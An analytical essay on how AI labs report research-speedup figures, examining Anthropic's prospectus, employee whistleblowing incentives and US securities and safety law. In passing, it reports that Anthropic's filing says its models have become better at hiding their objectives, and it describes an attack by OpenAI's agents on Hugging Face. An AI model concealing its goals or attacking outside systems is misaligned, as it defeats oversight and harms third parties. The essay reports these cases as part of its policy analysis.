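In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He called the pace towards recursive self-improvement "relentless" and said safety teams weren't slowing the race enough. He accepted that researchers had real reasons to stay, including access to information that outsiders lack. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which builds AI meant to be safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it needed people.

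### Did speedup claims play a part?

Benton comes closest to citing a speedup claim. He writes that companies are racing towards AI that improves itself, and links to Anthropic's June essay and OpenAI's page on research acceleration. But he wrote this two weeks after leaving, so the links show what he considered good evidence of the race, but not why he left. He also wants companies to publish more about their pace, so he objects to the speed rather than the disclosure.

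Coxon and Bengio objected to the same race, while Robinson's quoted complaints are about product launches and the failures that followed. Anthropic's 26% figure came out on 17 September, too late to have influenced Benton or Coxon. In any case, people inside a laboratory can see the acceleration for themselves, so they learn little from a press release about it.

A published figure is more likely to affect people outside a company than its employees. Comparing applications by seniority before and after the June essay would test this better than looking at a few resignations from companies with thousands of employees.

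### When staff know the figure

Staff can see the work for themselves, so they can contradict what their company says about it. In the earlier example, a fast company saved 3 units of value by telling regulators in confidence that it was slow. If an employee who knows the truth reports it, the company loses those 3 units and also faces fines and lost trust. If *n* employees know the truth and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

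| Employees who know | Chance that each speaks up | Chance that someone does | Penalty needed to keep the company honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 28.4 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 13.5 |
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 0.5 |

A company that wants to tell investors one thing and regulators another therefore has reason to let few people see both statements. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires the company to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

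In practice, employees don't act independently, because one dismissal can frighten all of them. They also know some figures better than others. An engineer with access to the software records could quickly spot a false figure for the share of code written by AI. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the recent acceleration came from AI, so few of them could confidently call an acceleration factor wrong.

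August's Risk Report suggests another limit, that few people would risk their job over a missing caveat. Its public version left one out, and the public learned about it from METR in November, apparently not from any of the employees who had the full text.

Employees can contradict their company more easily when the subject is danger. Seven weeks after Hubinger's post, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization." It might have written this anyway, but after the post it could hardly have told investors that only outsiders were worried.

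OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported on 1 October, may have made its staff more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company told The Wall Street Journal that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests, and all three feared that the company's account of the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

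OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Although the dispute didn't concern a speedup claim, an evaluator checking one relies on the same kind of conversation, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

### Which disclosures the law protects

SB 53 protects only employees who work on the risk of safety incidents, so it might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon or the engineer who compiles the code counts. Employees it does cover may report to the authorities, to someone in the company with authority over them, or to someone there with the power to fix the problem. They may report even if the company has not broken the law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through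 catastrophic risk.

The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, or journalists, among the people an employee may tell. An exaggerated speedup figure is a violation only if it makes a statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

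Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover current staff, former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could tell regulators or Congress about security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers. An employer that retaliated could have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages.

Employees who believe a company has misled investors can already report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC. Anthropic's listing also gives its staff the protection that public-company employees have when they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor.

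### Shares and the cost of speaking

Employees who own shares have a financial reason not to correct a flattering figure. An engineer who owns $5 million of stock and expects a correction to cut the price by 10% would expect to lose $500,000 by speaking up, and might also lose the job. An SEC whistleblower award could exceed that loss, since a $20 million penalty would bring the engineer $2–6 million, but only if the SEC imposes the penalty and collects it.

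A company can also use equity more directly to discourage former employees from criticizing it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman said OpenAI had never done so, and the company dropped the terms after the press reported them.

Employees who have sold enough shares to live on can resign or contradict their company with less financial risk. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees had already sold part of their holdings privately before the company filed. On the first day of public trading, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many more employees were about to become millionaires, and asked whether they would leave. An exodus after the offering could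 therefore reflect new wealth as much as staff views on automation.

Anthropic is also giving employees other than the founders a special class of stock that has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters, so they can still vote on those matters if they sell their ordinary shares. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. In a dispute with the trust over whether to slow down, the deciding votes could come from people who know how fast the research is going and whose wealth may depend on it.

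## Legal risk when investors and regulators are told different things

From 26 October 2026, investors, regulators, rivals and employees could all read the same Anthropic prospectus and compare it with what the company had said elsewhere. Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the registration had become effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead.

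### What the prospectus says about speed and danger

The prospectus puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% and daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. Investors therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 80% in May reflects a change in what the company counted. Revenue per employee is easier to check against the accounts. It rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to over $6.6 million a year later, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (Huxiu, 2026), but it depends on demand for Claude as well as on how fast employees work.

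Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that builds AI, which it calls "closing the loop", but it also lists this plan among its risks. It warns that a flaw in one model could pass into the next and compound across versions, and that misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine its research, including its safety research. Nolan reports that Anthropic also says its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

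In its SEC filing, Anthropic reports concerns inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten humanity without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes this sentence in full. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards "are incomplete".

Anthropic also tells investors that its positions on safety have brought it into conflict with the government. In February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational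 harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases. This differs from the threshold models, where a company attracts official action by looking fast, because Anthropic attracted it by being cautious.

### Too many warnings, or too few

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

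Critics still think the filing plays down the danger. Mowshowitz objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, mocks the filing's "comical understatements", such as the warning that a flaw spreading from model to model could hurt the company's ability to deploy "useful AI models".

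The criticism of the key sentence is fair, because investors learn from it that people are worried but not how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome is. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But an investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over the omission, because his estimate was already well known, and courts ask whether a statement misled people given everything else they could easily have learned.

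### Does it conflict with the Risk Report?

Forty-five times as much code can be consistent with the "not yet by a factor of 2" in August's public Risk Report because the two measure different things. For 45 times as much code, Kwa's simpler formula gives an uplift of 3.6 if coding used to take a third of researchers' time, or 6.7 if it took half. With Redwood Research's weights, overall AI progress would be about 1.7 or 2.2 times as fast. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code. A company could therefore honestly report 45 times as much code in one document and a speedup of "just under 2" in another.

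The statements about acceleration itself are harder to reconcile:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 14 August | Risk Report, private version | Central estimate just under 2, and plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Prospectus | "we may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it has happened |
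| 2 November | First amendment | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Has met the threshold |

All five could be true, since progress was speeding up during those three months. The October wording is still awkward, because Anthropic had known since August that its progress might already have doubled, yet it described noticing an acceleration too late as a future possibility. An investor could reasonably have concluded that no such acceleration was in sight. The first amendment corrected that impression within a week, and Europa Press reported the next day that Anthropic considered itself close to the threshold.

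### How an inconsistency becomes a legal claim

US law doesn't require a company to use the same words with everyone, but a company faces legal risk when a statement misleads the people who relied on it. If the company told someone else something different, that can help prove the statement was misleading.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the strictest rule for a public offering. Buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it became effective. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. The banks therefore have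 a strong reason to demand records behind every number. A company can produce those records much more easily for a count of code than for a figure for how much AI speeds up its work.

The test applies on the effective date, so Anthropic's amendments matter. By the time people bought in the offering on 18 November, Anthropic had replaced the vaguer October wording with a statement that it had met its threshold.

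Anthropic (2026) reported that it and existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for a total of about $93.5 billion. If a false statement came to light and the price fell 10% below $83 as a result, buyers who still held their shares could claim up to about $9.4 billion. The actual figure would be lower because buyers must trace their shares to the offering. This is difficult for anyone who bought on the market, since employees could sell other shares from the first day of trading.

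A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 40% chance that progress has doubled could therefore be material, even though it probably hasn't doubled. The people who sued Basic had sold their shares after the company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who sold too cheaply could likewise sue a company that understated its speedup to calm regulators.

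Outside a prospectus, companies have more freedom to stay silent. The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers untrue statements and half-truths, meaning accurate statements that leave out something the listener needs. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't cover pure silence, so a company that never mentions acceleration is usually safe under it. But a company may be liable if it says "AI writes 90% of our code" to show how fast its research has become, while knowing that most of the code goes unused. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

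Most speedup figures are estimates, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare* (2015) on opinions in registration statements is relevant. A company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if it omits facts about the opinion's basis that make it misleading. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company doesn't have to disclose every fact against its opinion, because investors know that opinions involve weighing evidence. But "we estimate a 3x speedup" would be risky if it rested on an informal Slack poll and a more careful internal study had found 1.5x.

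### What warnings and forecasts can protect

A long risk section helps a company only with risks that haven't yet happened. In 2018, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although it had recently found a flaw exposing the data of Google+ users. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, since warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's October wording would have been open to the same objection if the company had known then that it was past the threshold, but by its private estimate, being past it was only plausible.

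Forecasts get more protection than statements about the past. A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that aren't yet filing regular public reports, but a similar doctrine developed by courts can still protect forecasts with specific warnings in those cases. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the 1995 law when it predicts how much research Claude will lead next year, but not when it describes what Claude did last September.

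### Enforcement over exaggerated AI claims

Private companies have no prospectus, but Rule 10b-5 applies whenever anyone buys or sells a security, including in a private funding round. The SEC can also bring some cases for negligence alone. Prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, even though the company never went public. They say he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when the actual automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

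| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser, 2024 | It used AI to analyze clients' data and choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | SEC order, no penalty |
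| Nate, shopping app, 2025 | AI completed purchases without people | Contractors did the work | Criminal charges carrying up to 20 years each, and an SEC lawsuit |
| Workado, AI-text detector, 2025 | Its detector was 98% accurate | A test on general text found 53% | Federal Trade Commission order, no penalty |

The Presto case is the closest to a dispute over a speedup claim, because it was about how much work people still did. Presto, then listed on Nasdaq, also failed to disclose that another company had supplied the speech recognition in its early units. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

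Investors can also sue over AI claims in a prospectus. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let shareholders proceed with claims that GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, had misdescribed its use of AI in its offering documents.

These cases depended on simple facts, such as whether a person or a machine entered an order. None depended on whether AI had made research 1.7 or 2.2 times as fast, which honest experts disagree about. A company with a defensible method and a clear definition therefore faces much less risk from these precedents than one whose AI hardly exists. The precedents are most relevant to claims such as "fully automated" and "without human input", which an employee's testimony or a log file can disprove.

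### When the audience is a regulator or the public

Securities law mostly punishes overstatement, because buyers lose money when a company turns out to be worse than it said. With safety regulators, the risk is understating danger. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. Anthropic's factor of 2 comes from its voluntary policy, and the company published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. A false claim to be below 2 would break the ban on misleading statements about following the framework only if the SB 53 framework relied on the same threshold. It could also break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it misled people about that risk.

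SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than shareholders could claim. An executive who lies to a federal agency can go to prison.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has wider reach because it can act against any business practice that deceives customers, without proving intent. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

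Nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating speedup claims. But subpoenas let it compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote to each other, and a company can't predict which inconsistencies will interest investigators. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can impose an order lasting many years and then seek fines for each breach.

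A speedup claim could also be used against a company in a lawsuit about safety failures rather than exaggeration, such as California's against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company that has told investors how much work its agents do on their own will find it harder to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen what they might do. If OpenAI plays down its agents' abilities in court, its lawyers will have to reconcile that with whatever it tells investors when it sells shares, which could be in 2027.

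### "3 times faster" and "below 2"

If a company tells investors that AI has made it 3 times faster but tells a regulator that the figure is below 2, whether it has a legal problem depends largely on a few words missing from those statements.

In the first version, the company defines both figures. It tells investors, "Our engineers finish coding tasks 3 times as fast as they would without AI." It tells the regulator, "Our models are improving less than twice as fast as in 2024." If coding used to take half the time needed for a research result, the total time per result falls to 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 of its previous level, so research is 1.5 times as fast. If research produces two thirds of AI progress, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast. Both statements are true, and anyone who read both could see why they differ. The company could still be liable if it used the coding figure as evidence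 of faster research while knowing that the extra code had achieved nothing.

In the second version, it tells investors "AI has made our research 3 times faster" and tells the regulator "AI has made our research less than 2 times faster." At least one statement is now false on any ordinary reading:

| True factor | Told to investors | Told to the regulator | Who was misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Too high | True | Investors |
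| 2.5 | Too high | Too low | Both |
| 3 | True | Too low | The regulator |

The company might reply, perhaps truthfully, that it was using two definitions and didn't state them. A court would still ask what each audience reasonably understood, and the company's letter to the regulator would be strong evidence that it knew of a lower figure when it gave investors the higher one. An innocent difference between measures therefore becomes evidence of intent when the company leaves out the definitions.

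Keeping an SB 53 summary confidential offers the company little protection. The summary's public-records exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy, and an employee could take both the summary and the document given to investors to the SEC.

### One figure, vagueness or silence

How fear of liability affects a company's disclosures depends on where it makes them. In an invented example, an exact speedup figure is worth 3 to a company and has a 20% chance of proving misleading. A range is worth 2 and has a 5% chance. Silence is worth 0 and carries no risk in a blog post, but in a prospectus it has a 30% chance of counting as a material omission. The table shows the company's expected gain for different losses from being found liable.

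| Cost of liability | Exact figure | Range | Silence in a blog post | Silence in a prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 50 | −7 | −0.5 | 0 | −15 |

The company publishes an exact figure when the cost of liability is low and switches to a range as that cost rises. If the cost rises further, it says nothing in a blog post, but in a prospectus a range remains the best choice even at the highest cost, because saying nothing there is also risky.

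Anthropic's behavior fits this fairly well. In the prospectus, it gave numbers for code, which it can count from its own records. It described acceleration relative to a threshold, and revised that description twice in fifteen days as the sale approached. Securities law gave it a good reason to do this whether or not it wanted to impress anyone. Legal pressure also discouraged concealment. In August, when the only public document was a voluntary safety report, the caveat about possibly exceeding 2 stayed private. By November, when buyers could sue over material omissions, Anthropic said publicly that it had crossed the threshold.

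Liability is therefore unlikely to make a company give every audience the same speedup figure. The company has little reason to do so as long as each figure is true and it says what it counted. Liability does encourage companies to keep statements consistent when readers can compare them, and to be vague about anything they can't prove. A rule requiring companies to define every figure they publish would probably help readers more than larger fines, which could lead cautious companies to publish fewer figures outside their filings.
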